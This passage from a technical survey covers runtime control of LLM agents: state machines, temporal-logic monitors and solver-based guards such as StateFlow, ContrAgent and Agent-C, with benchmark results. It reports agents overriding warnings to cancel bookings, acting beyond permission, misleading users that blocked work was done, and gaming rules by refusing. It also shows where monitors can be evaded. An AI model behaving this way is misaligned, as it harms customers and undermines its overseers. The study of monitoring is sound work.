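To find out why answers were wrong, Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed HotpotQA runs each for ReAct and chain-of-thought.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including endless repetition | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answer that didn't match the reference wording | 29% | 28% |

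Invented facts caused more than half of the chain-of-thought failures in the sample and none of the ReAct failures, which is good evidence for requiring Observations to come from a tool. But nearly half of the ReAct failures came from faulty reasoning, which the order of labels can't prevent. Yao and colleagues suspected that the fixed alternation contributed to these errors by making reasoning less flexible. Format constraints can harm answers in a similar way. In a separate sample of 50 correct ReAct runs, 6% still contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought.

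A Thought can also be true but have no effect on the Action that follows it. The shop's agent might write "I should read the order before I refund anything" and then call `refund`. A Thought followed by an Action is legal, so a monitor that checks only labels allows the refund. To catch the mistake, it would also have to check which tool the Action calls and which calls came before.

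## State machines that choose the agent's prompts and tools

The program around the model can keep track of the task with a finite-state machine in which each state has its own instructions and permitted tools. The program gives the model the instructions and tools for the current state, runs the call the model writes, and picks the next state. For example, it can prevent the shop's agent from refunding an order it never read by making `refund` available only after the agent has read the order.

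Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, gave this design a formal definition. Entering a state triggers a fixed series of actions, each of which adds a message to the history: a piece of prompt text, a model response or a tool result. A transition function then picks the next state:

δ: S × Γ* → S

Here S is the set of states and Γ* is the set of possible histories. The run ends at a final state or after a maximum number of transitions. δ can depend on the entire history, which has no fixed length, so the design is strictly a finite-state machine only if the rules distinguish a fixed set of outcomes, such as "success" and "error".

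### The refund agent, state by state

| State | Instructions | Permitted tool | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Find the customer | `find_user` | Read order |
| Read order | Read the order in the message | `get_order` | Decide, or Fix number after an error |
| Fix number | Check the order number and try again | `get_order` | Decide, or Ask a person after an error |
| Decide | Compare the order with the refund policy | none | Refund or Done |
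| Refund | Pay back the price | `refund` | Notify |
| Notify | Confirm the refund | `notify` | Done |
| Ask a person | none | none | Done |

Suppose a customer writes that the lamp from order 4817 arrived broken. In Identify, the model finds the customer. In Read order, it swaps two digits and requests order 4871, and the tool returns "order not found". The program detects the error and moves to Fix number, where the prompt contains the failed call and the customer's message. The model corrects the number and the tool returns the order. In Decide, the model has no tools and outputs "refund". The program then moves to Refund and Notify, and the run ends.

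If the payment service times out during a `refund` call, the money may already have moved, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. The program should therefore go to a state that checks for a payment before allowing another attempt. Wu and colleagues note that separate states for different errors give more control but make the machine more complex.

Leaving a tool out of the prompt doesn't block it, because the model may still call it if its name appeared earlier in the conversation. The runtime also has to reject calls to tools that the current state doesn't permit. *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) instead describes the state machine to the model in ordinary language, without a program to enforce it. Its agent plays a strategy game using states such as "aggressive" and conditions such as "when resources exceed threshold". The developer doesn't have to write exact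 rules, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow the ones it is given.

### Transitions decided by code or by a model

In the refund agent, code controls every transition except the one out of the Decide state, where the model's answer determines whether the shop pays the refund. For example, when `get_order` returns an error in the Read order state, the program always moves to Fix number, whichever model it uses.

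*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a set of states, a function that turns each state into a prompt, and a function that turns the state and the model's response into the next state. Both functions are deterministic, so only the model's response can vary between runs. A transition is therefore independent of the model only if it doesn't depend on that response. For example, if the program moves on when the model outputs "verified", the model's response still determines the transition, even though code checks for the word.

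When the model chooses the next state, there is still some protection, because the program accepts only the listed states. The model can wrongly approve a refund in Decide, but it can't reach Refund without first reading an order. When code chooses the next state, a poor rule can also cause mistakes. For example, a program that looks for the word "error" anywhere in a tool's result would treat an order for the book *The Comedy of Errors* as an error.

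Many systems combine transitions chosen by a model with transitions set by rules. *UFO3* (2025), which controls agents on several devices, lets a model choose some transitions and uses rules for errors, timeouts and outside events. In *MarkovSim*, an engineer's approval moves the planning agent to its final state. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks the conditions on the transitions first and consults the model only if more than one transition remains. In one of its examples, which involves counting the objects in a scene, the model identifies the type of question and lists the relevant objects, and ordinary code counts them.

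### What StateFlow achieved in 2024

Wu and colleagues compared StateFlow with ReAct on 1,034 database questions, 200 Bash command-line tasks and ALFWorld's 134 household tasks. For the database questions, the program always began by listing the tables. The model then inspected them in an Observe state, wrote a query in Solve, and judged the result in Verify. Any failed command led to an Error state, and only the choice to finish depended on the model's judgement.

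The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, so the scores are of historical interest. Costs are in US dollars for the whole set of tasks.

| Tasks and model | Success: ReAct | Success: StateFlow | Cost: ReAct | Cost: StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 63.7% | 17.70 | 3.82 |
| Database, GPT-4 | 60.2% | 69.3% | 147.00 | 36.00 |
| Bash, GPT-3.5 | 32.5% | 36.0% | 3.28 | 0.63 |
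| Bash, GPT-4 | 31.5% | 39.0% | 20.40 | 5.02 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 83.3% | 6.60 | 2.60 |

The savings came mainly from shorter prompts. On the database questions, ReAct sent 2,043 tokens of instructions and examples with every call, while the longest instruction in StateFlow had about 400.

Some of the improvement came from a better workflow rather than from the state machine. When the researchers rewrote ReAct's examples to show the agent inspecting the tables first, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 57.7%, about half of StateFlow's gain. The same change slightly lowered GPT-4's score, so good examples were a less dependable way to convey the workflow than the state machine.

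Removing states one at a time gives a better idea of what helped. Without Observe, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 63.7% to 57.8%, and the share of failed commands rose from 7% to 17%. Without Error, the success rate was 58.8%. Removing Verify, the state that relied on the model's judgement of its own work, lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points.

Most of the failures in ALFWorld occurred in the state for finding and picking up an object. The model hallucinated the object's location, took the wrong object, or went back and forth between the same places. The state machine kept the agent in the right state but couldn't determine where it should look. Splitting the states into smaller ones raised the success rate to 88.8%.

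A machine like this also can't handle a situation its developer left out. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) criticises such designs for fixing the states before the run begins. The refund agent has no state for an exchange, so if the customer wants a new lamp instead of a refund, the developer or a program that generates state machines has to add one.

### Showing, telling or enforcing

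StateFlow changes the prompt, the workflow and the available actions together, so its results can't show how much each contributes. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) kept the task and model the same and varied only how the agent learned about the state.

The main test was a simulated purchasing project with 5 to 18 steps, some of which depended on others. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. The agent carried out a step by writing a line with the step's code and a new work-order number. A program outside the model recorded each step as to do, blocked, done or cancelled, and marked a step as done only after receiving a valid line.

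The researchers compared four levels of influence:

- **Transcript:** the agent sees only the plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** the program also shows the exact status of every step.
- **Directive:** the program tells the agent what to do about the current request, for example that the step is done and it should not repeat it.
- **Enforcement:** the program gives the same directive and refuses any action that the recorded state forbids.

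In one run, the user mentioned a delivery insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. With the checklist, the agent acknowledged that the step was done but ordered the certificate again, whereas with a directive it ordered nothing.

The table shows the percentage of projects with 15 steps that the agent completed without a single mistake.

| Level | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with thinking |
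|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 32 | 50 | 63 |
| Checklist | 36 | 59 | 88 |
| Directive | 75 | 87 | 95 |
| Enforcement | 97 | 98 | 93 |

Enforcement helped the weaker agents most. With thinking on, the difference between directives and enforcement was not statistically significant. A clear prompt was enough for the strongest agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking. Given only the transcript, it completed 16 of 32 projects when the plan didn't say that each step should happen once, and all 32 when it did.

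The high scores under enforcement are weak evidence about the agents themselves, because a simple script that tried to carry out every request scored 99% behind the same gate. Part of the larger model's gain over directives also depends on the scoring, which counted a code quoted in a refusal as an action.

The gate can only refuse actions, so it can't make the agent take one. When the researchers moved the directives from the user's message to the system prompt, the smaller model often didn't follow them, and its score under enforcement fell from 97% to 26%. In 70 of 86 cases, the smaller model's reply also misled the user by reading as if the refused work had been done. Telling the model about the refusal in the same turn eliminated this problem. A refund agent needs the same notice, or it may promise the customer a refund that the program has blocked.

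### Where enforcement failed

The gate's weakest part was its event mapping, in which a model call matched each request to a step before code applied the rules. When the researchers reworded the requests, about 98% of the matches were still correct, but success fell from 100% to 78% under enforcement and from 92% to 58% under directives. For instance, the model confused "the major equipment acquisition" with a different equipment order. The program then reported the step as blocked or already done, and the agent skipped it.

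Correct states don't guarantee that the agent does what the user wants either. In a version of the test with real tools, when asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites without permission and then did the step. Every call was legal when the agent made it. Success rose from 88% to 96% when steps the user hadn't requested were also refused, but with 50 projects this difference was not significant.

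Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. A model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, and the program checked each call that would change a booking. With Qwen3-235B, the results over 100 runs were:

| Level | Tasks passed | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39% | 26 |
| State shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent could override | 49% | 8 |
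| Enforcement | 54% | 0 |

In one run, the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation. The agent overrode the warning and cancelled the booking as a goodwill gesture. Enforcement would have prevented the cancellation.

Qwen3.6-35B passed 73.0% of tasks without the gate and 75.5% with it, a difference that could be chance. The rules could have caught a violation in only 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its mistakes were wrong flights, payment details or passenger data in otherwise permitted calls.

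Enforcement lowered the smaller model's score on PM-Bench. This benchmark simulates a week in which the agent has to notice when tasks are due, often from a cue in a short text. Scores combine how many due tasks the agent chose with how many of its choices were due. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the transcript, 0.72 with a checklist and 0.55 with enforcement. The gate refused about 22 choices per run. It refused 17 correct ones because the model that judged whether a task was due had missed the task's cue. All runs used the same simulated week, so the exact scores may not generalise.

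For the refund agent, these results support enforcing rules that code can check from the record, such as a requirement that the agent has read the order. Deciding whether a customer's message describes damage requires judgement, and a gate based on another model's answer could block valid refunds.

### Subtasks that return to their caller

A flat state machine is awkward when several states can open the same subtask, because the program has to return to whichever state opened it. If every tool in the refund agent shared one state for correcting failed calls, the program would have to record which call had failed. If only a few states open the subtask, a developer can give each one its own copy. SHERPA also allows states inside other states, and a transition on an outer state applies to every state inside it. The developer still defines every level in advance, so the machine remains finite-state.

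Copies are no longer enough if subtasks of the same kind can nest without limit. Suppose the shop can refund an order only after closing it, and can close a replacement order only after closing the order it replaced. The broken lamp came in order 3, which replaced order 2. The program uses a stack to remember where to return, with Z marking the bottom.

| Event | Current state | Stack (top at left) |
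|---|---|---|
| The agent approves a refund for order 3 | Refund | Z |
| Order 3 is open: push Refund | Close order 3 | Refund, Z |
| Order 3 replaced order 2: push Close order 3 | Close order 2 | Close order 3, Refund, Z |
| The agent closes order 2: pop | Close order 3 | Refund, Z |
| The agent closes order 3: pop | Refund | Z |

Without the stack, the program couldn't determine whether to continue with the refund or close another order after closing order 2. Even if it ignored the order numbers, it would have to close as many orders as it found on the way back through the chain. This is the same pattern as matching a's with b's, so no finite-state machine can handle chains of every length.

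As with nested brackets, a depth limit makes the system finite-state again. With two possible return states and at most three open subtasks, there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 stacks. The refund agent has nine states, counting Done and a new state for closing orders, so a finite-state machine with one state for each combination of stack and agent state needs at most 15 × 9 = 135 states. Any real agent has a limited budget, which also limits the depth, so the stack mainly shortens the description, as it did for Formal-LLM's plans.

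In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) proves a general version of this correspondence. A model with a finite context and deterministic output is equivalent to a finite-state machine. If the model can open nested subtasks, each of which has a limited number of children and returns only to its parent, the system is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, even though each model call receives only a small part of the task. Adding unlimited memory that the agent can search by reference can make the system as powerful as a general-purpose computer. A stack therefore describes an agent's control flow only if the agent can't bypass it by using other storage, such as files.

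### Evidence from the Tower of Hanoi

*Planning with Transformers* tests whether a model can learn to use this kind of memory. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is over a million for 20 disks.

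The program stores these instructions on a stack and gives the model only the top one. To move two disks from peg A to peg C, the model replaces the first instruction with three: move the small disk to B, move the large disk to C, and move the small disk to C. This is how a pushdown automaton expands a grammar rule. For 20 disks, the stack needs at most 39 instructions, so the model never has to read the million moves of the plan.

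Futuhi and Sturtevant trained a small model from scratch on individual instructions for puzzles with 1 to 20 disks, holding out 15% of the instructions. The model solved every puzzle in that range. An earlier version used numbered memory locations instead of a stack. It averaged 92% on puzzles with up to 15 disks when only 5% of the instructions were held out. Most of its errors came from calculating the next location, which a stack makes unnecessary.

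A model trained to explore mazes with a stack failed only one of 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B, which is about 778 times larger but did not have this training, failed every search with the same stack. A stack is therefore not enough unless the model has learned what to push onto it.

In this work, the stack determines which instruction the model sees, but nothing stops the model from putting a large disk on a small one. The model's accuracy comes from training on puzzles with a known solution method, and it was not tested on puzzles larger than those in training. To guarantee legal moves, the program would have to check each one against the rules before carrying it out.

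## Monitors over sequences of tool calls

A state machine that lays out a whole task works only if the developer foresees every step the agent may need. A monitor can instead enforce a single rule and allow everything else. A shop might require only that its agent authenticate the customer before reading an order. The agent can then read several orders, skip a refund or answer a question about delivery, and the monitor intervenes only when a call breaks the rule.

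### From a sentence to a three-state machine

Crouse and colleagues specified the Thought-Action-Observation loop with operators from linear temporal logic. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version of this logic for finite traces, called LTLf, in a monitor named ContrAgent. It suits agents because every run ends. LTLf adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

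- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step before the run ends.
- G p: p holds at every step from now to the end.
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every step until then.

Let a stand for a successful authentication and r for a call that reads an order. The shop's rule is then

(¬r U a) ∨ G ¬r

The first half means that the agent reads no order until it has authenticated the customer. U requires the authentication to happen eventually, so the second half is needed for runs in which the agent never reads an order.

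Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite-state machine. One way to build it is to work out what remains of the formula after each event. For p U q, nothing remains to be satisfied if q held. If only p held, p U q remains. If neither held, the formula is permanently false. In the shop's rule, an authentication makes the whole formula true, reading an order first makes both halves false, and any other call leaves the formula unchanged. The machine's three states are therefore true, false and the original formula.

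| State | What remains of the rule | Successful `find_user` | `get_order` | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not authenticated | all of it | → Authenticated | → Violated | no change |
| Authenticated | nothing | no change | no change | no change |
| Violated | it is false for good | no change | no change | no change |

The first two are accept states. The next table shows the machine's steps on two traces about the broken lamp from order 4817. In the bad trace, the customer mistypes an email address, and the agent continues because it already has the order number.

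| Call | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_user` finds the customer → Authenticated | `find_user` returns "user not found" → Not authenticated |
| 2 | `get_order` → Authenticated | `get_order` → Violated |
| 3 | `refund` → Authenticated | |
| 4 | `notify` → Authenticated | |

The monitor sees each call before it runs, so it can block the second call of the bad trace. The monitor must then return to "Not authenticated", because the blocked call never ran. Otherwise a single blocked call would leave the agent in "Violated" for the rest of the run. ContrAgent also removes rejected calls from its trace.

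The verdict also depends on the event mapping. If a stood for any call to `find_user`, even a failed one, the bad trace would pass.

Other rules concern future calls, such as G(refund → F notify), which requires a notification after every refund. Just after a refund, the rule is unmet, but the agent can still satisfy it. ContrAgent blocks a call only if no continuation could satisfy the rule. When the agent tries to finish, ContrAgent reminds it of any unmet requirements, and if the agent ends the run anyway, the rule counts as violated.

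### An authenticated customer with someone else's order

In a test from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, a simulated customer, Sophia Hernandez, gives her own email address and asks to return a laptop from Ethan Thomas's order, insisting that his account is also hers. The three-state machine would let the agent read the order because Sophia has authenticated. The shop wants the agent to authenticate the order's owner, but the machine's states don't record who authenticated.

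One solution is to run a copy of the machine for each customer. Ethan's copy moves to "Authenticated" only when `find_user` returns Ethan, and it reacts to `get_order` only when the order is his. Sophia's authentication doesn't change Ethan's copy, so reading his order when only she has authenticated is a violation in his copy. The program can create each copy when the customer first appears in the trace. A single machine would need a state for every possible set of authenticated customers, which is more than a million states for twenty customers.

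First-order temporal logic can express a single rule that begins "for every customer", instead of a separate copy of the rule for each customer. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) evaluates such rules by collecting the relevant values from the trace, substituting each one into the rule, and checking the results separately.

ContrAgent keeps the data in variables outside the machine. For example, it could store the authenticated customer's name and compare it with a field of each later call. The machine receives only the true-or-false result, so it stays small. One variable is enough for τ-bench, whose policy allows the agent to help only one customer per conversation.

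In all these designs, the monitor also needs its own access to the shop's database to look up who owns the order, because the call `get_order` with the number 4817 doesn't include that information.

### Agent-C's rule language

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, which combines database access with a constraint solver. Adapted to the shop's tools, its rule for reading an order is:

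`Before(get_order(order), True, f: find_user(email), output(f) != "user not found" && owner(order) == output(f))`

Whenever the agent calls `get_order`, it must have called `find_user` earlier, and that earlier call must have returned the owner of this order. The `True` means that the rule applies to every order. A developer could replace it with a condition, for example to cover only orders above a certain price. `owner` is a function, written by the tool's developer, that looks up a value in the database without changing anything. In first-order logic, the rule becomes:

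for every step t at which the agent calls `get_order(o)`, there is a step t′ < t at which it called `find_user` and received owner(o)

The language has four other predicates. `After` requires a later call, such as a notification after a refund. `Forall` sets a condition on every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition. `Seq` requires two calls to happen in a given order, so a run with neither call breaks a `Seq` rule but satisfies a `Before` rule. Developers can combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", as long as no rule depends on database values or tool outputs that don't exist yet.

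A policy can be mistranslated into a rule even when the rule language is precise. The retail policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The rule printed in the paper accepts the original method or any payment name that contains the text "gift_card". The paper describes this as a faithful translation, but the rule doesn't check that the card exists. An agent could satisfy the rule with an invented card number, and only the refund tool could then stop the payment.

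### Checking a call with a solver

Before a call runs, Agent-C writes the trace as a list of logical facts: which tool the agent called at each step, the arguments, what the tool returned, and the relevant database values. It adds the proposed call, combines the facts with all the rules, and passes the resulting formula to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true). A solution describes a complete run that starts with these calls and obeys every rule. If no solution exists, Agent-C rejects the call.

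The monitor applies the viable-prefix test from token masking to tool calls. It allows a call if the sequence so far, including that call, can still be completed without breaking a rule. Requiring every possible continuation to obey the rules would be far too strict, because the agent could always break a rule later.

For Sophia's request, `find_user` returned Sophia at step 1, but the order proposed for step 2 belongs to Ethan. The rule requires a step before step 2 that returned Ethan. Nothing the agent does later can add one, so no solution exists.

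Agent-C is similar to a finite-state monitor but uses a solver. For rules that mention only tool names, the two would give the same verdicts. The monitor takes one step per event however long the run is, while the solver's formula grows with the trace. Agent-C reuses the solver's earlier work to save time and limits each check to two minutes. It allows a call only if the solver finds a solution, so a check that times out should block the call.

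When the model replies without calling a tool, Agent-C checks whether the run may end there. If a required notification is missing, the run ends with an error, because Agent-C can't make the agent send it. The paper proves that every run that ends without this error complies with the rules, assuming no other program changes the database during the run.

Checking all the rules together can catch a tool call that would make it impossible to satisfy them all, which separate monitors can miss. Suppose one rule requires a notification after every refund, and another forbids notifications once the agent has recorded that a customer wants no more messages. ContrAgent checks each rule separately, so for a customer who has opted out, it would allow the refund and then block the notification. Agent-C would block the refund, because no run could satisfy both rules after it. ContrAgent does test its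 rules for conflicts in advance, but it only checks that at least one run satisfies them all. These two rules would pass that test because a run without a refund satisfies both.

### Trying again

With an open-weight model, Agent-C generates each call piece by piece under a grammar. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes and regenerates only that argument. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C backtracks to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty to avoid repeating the violation.

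Agent-C can't backtrack like this with a closed model, so it discards the whole call and resends the full prompt. In both modes, if it reaches the attempt limit, it adds an error message to the trace, which the model receives at its next step.

The paper compares the two modes with Qwen3-8B. Both obeyed every rule, but resampling cost more and completed fewer tasks.

| | Retail: backtracking | Retail: resampling | Airline: backtracking | Airline: resampling |
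|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed within the rules | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens per agent invocation | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Discarded output tokens per invocation | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

### What 100% conformance means

The main tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, plus 34 adversarial tasks in which the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The rates without Agent-C depend heavily on the adversarial tasks.

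| Conformance without Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail tasks | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary airline tasks | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial retail tasks | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial airline tasks | 47.1% | 78.4% |

On the ordinary tasks alone, both models averaged about 86%.

The developers translated the policies into Agent-C's language, enforced the resulting rules, and measured conformance by analysing the finished traces. The paper describes no independent check of whether a trace followed the original policy. If conformance was measured against the same rules that were enforced, a working implementation was bound to score 100%. In that case, the result confirms that the software enforces its rules but doesn't show whether those rules match the policy.

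The harm score is better evidence because the researchers listed the malicious calls for each adversarial task by hand. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the adversarial retail tasks and 12% of the adversarial airline tasks. For example, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account when the customer had paid by credit card. With Agent-C, it carried out none of the harmful requests. But each group has only 17 tasks, so one task changes the score by six points.

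According to the abstract, utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The paper's tables give lower averages for the ordinary tasks, 66.1% to 69.3% and 61.0% to 64.3%, but the gains are still about three points. A task counts towards utility only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule, so some of the gain may come from tasks the agent could already complete, but only by breaking a rule.

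The paper also tested two existing guards on three sizes of Qwen3. AgentSpec lets developers write rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response, but its conditions cannot refer to the tools' database. DynaGuard is a language model that reads the written policy and judges each call. The results for Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks were:

| Guard | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Utility, ordinary tasks | Harm, adversarial tasks |
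|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

In one run, a customer gave an order number at the start of the conversation, and the agent read the order and disclosed its details without authenticating the customer. DynaGuard did not block this, although it rejected so many other calls that few tasks succeeded. AgentSpec came closer to Agent-C, and its utility with this model was slightly higher than Agent-C's on the airline tasks (38.7% compared with 35.8%). Agent-C's developers configured the other two systems and chose the measure of conformance, so the comparison probably favours Agent-C.

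Agent-C took about 480 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

### Rules written by a model

Writing such rules takes expertise, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also used to translate the retail policy into rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.1% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, both the same as with the handwritten rules.

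This test could easily miss a serious mistake. The paper prints two versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile, one handwritten and one by Claude. The handwritten version requires the profile to belong to the customer the agent has authenticated. Claude's version requires only that the agent has successfully looked up some customer, so after authenticating Sophia, the agent could open Ethan's profile. This is the same gap as in the three-state machine, yet the paper describes both versions as correct. The ordinary tasks aren't designed to exploit this gap, so the adversarial ones would have been a better test.

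### ContrAgent and the cost of checking

ContrAgent translates each call into a row of true-or-false values, such as whether the agent is calling `refund` and whether the amount is at most $42. Counters outside the machine keep totals, such as calls made or tokens used. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after receiving approval, the monitor blocks it because the amount is over $42, even though the events are in the right order. In one of the paper's tests, checking added 0.16 milliseconds per call.

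Each rule is an assume-guarantee contract, an idea from engineering. The assumption is what the agent's environment must provide, and the guarantee is what the agent must do in return. For refunds, the contract could assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data and guarantee that the agent stays within the authorized limit. If the service returns invalid data, ContrAgent reports a fault in the environment rather than in the agent. Agent-C doesn't make this distinction. Xiao and colleagues also criticise Agent-C for relying on token-level control of the model, but this criticism applies only to backtracking, not to resampling.

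ContrAgent was tested live on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
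| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the judge prevented as many or nearly as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but they also stopped the agent from doing much of its permitted work. This got worse as procedures grew. With ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. But ContrAgent couldn't make up for the weaker model's lack of ability, and completion of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%.

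Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from the benchmark's published procedures, so the test shows how well enforcement works when the rules are nearly complete. On recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same contracts flagged only about 75% of the unsafe runs, and the researchers attribute the misses to rules the contracts didn't cover. The contracts flagged 55% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's unsafe runs. These results are hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test, although the two tests used different samples of runs. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent is based on that company's software.

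The same contracts can score finished runs. On τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues counted a task as reliable only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts without breaking any of their 37 encoded rules. Claude 3.7 succeeded all four times on 25 to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. The main cause was the rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the model broke in at least 97% of its successful runs. Leaving out this rule raised its score from zero to between 19 and 59%. A conformance figure therefore means little without the list of rules, because some violations, such as reading a stranger's order, are much more serious than this one.

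### Partial credit and training

AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and scores a trace by the share of the total weight that it satisfies:

compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

Suppose the shop gives weight 2 to authenticating before reading an order, weight 2 to reading the order before refunding it, and weight 1 to notifying the customer. An agent that skips only the notification scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. During a run, AgentLTL can also check each proposed call against the rules it can already decide at that point.

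Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks with arithmetic tools and generated the rules for each task from a reference solution. The models usually chose the right tools but often called them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but satisfied only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. In these tasks, an agent can reach the right answer with its calls out of order. But if an agent reads a customer's purchase details before authenticating the customer, issuing the correct refund afterward doesn't make that access acceptable.

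They also used the score to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. On two task patterns left out of training, compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers from 8% to 46%. Compliance made up half the reward, with the rest based on correct answers and similarity to the reference trace, so the result doesn't show how much the compliance score contributed. One pattern in the full benchmark, which combines nested loops with branching, remained at 0% correct.

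An agent can also satisfy a rule that begins "for every" by doing nothing. One AgentLTL rule, meant to catch answers from memory, requires every name, file path or number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. A refusal contains nothing to check, so it passes. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the additional passes from the larger models were refusals.

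### What to do after a violation

The simplest response is to block the call without explanation, but the agent may then mislead the customer, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Explaining the problem also gives the model a chance to recover. ContrAgent's messages name the violated contract and, where possible, the missing step, for example "call check_policy first". In one Agent-C run, Qwen3-8B tried to read an order before authenticating the customer. After the rejection, it looked the customer up by name and zip code, then completed the task. But an explanation doesn't always help. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, the agent sometimes didn't try again after receiving the message, and completion fell from 90% to 83%.

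AgentLTL's experiments compare two responses to rule violations. "Block-and-warn" blocks the call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
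| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved five models and raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85. Soft-block lowered the average from 0.76 to 0.75 because a run that ends early can't complete its remaining steps. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models in the table, although the paper's text says four.

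Agents rarely repeated a blocked call, so the loophole in block-and-warn did little damage here. It would still be unacceptable for refunds, because an agent could get one paid by repeating the call. A shop could keep the explanation but block the call every time.

The monitor can also replace the forbidden call. ContrAgent can redirect a call to an alternative the developer has chosen, whereas Agent-C resamples and lets the model choose another call. A replacement is safe when it only adds a check, such as authenticating the customer before reading the order. If a customer asked for a refund to PayPal and the monitor sent it to the original credit card instead, the refund would comply with the policy but not with the customer's request. The agent would have to tell the customer and get their agreement first.

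Stopping the run prevents further violations but can also cause harm. If the monitor stops the agent after it has paid a refund but before it notifies the customer, the customer doesn't know about the payment. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state and conclude that the right response depends on the task.

When the rules don't settle a decision, the monitor can refer it to a person. ContrAgent can pass a blocked call to a human, and in several Agent-C tests the agent handed the conversation over when it could not continue within the policy. The person may also be the customer. τ-bench's policy requires the customer's explicit agreement before any change to an order. Agent-C adds a tool called `action_confirmed` to record this agreement, and the rules require a call to it before the change. But the model makes that call,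 so the trace can satisfy the rule even if the customer never agreed. To prevent this, the program would have to get the confirmation directly from the customer, for example through a button that the model can't press.

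## Where the grammar or automaton comes from

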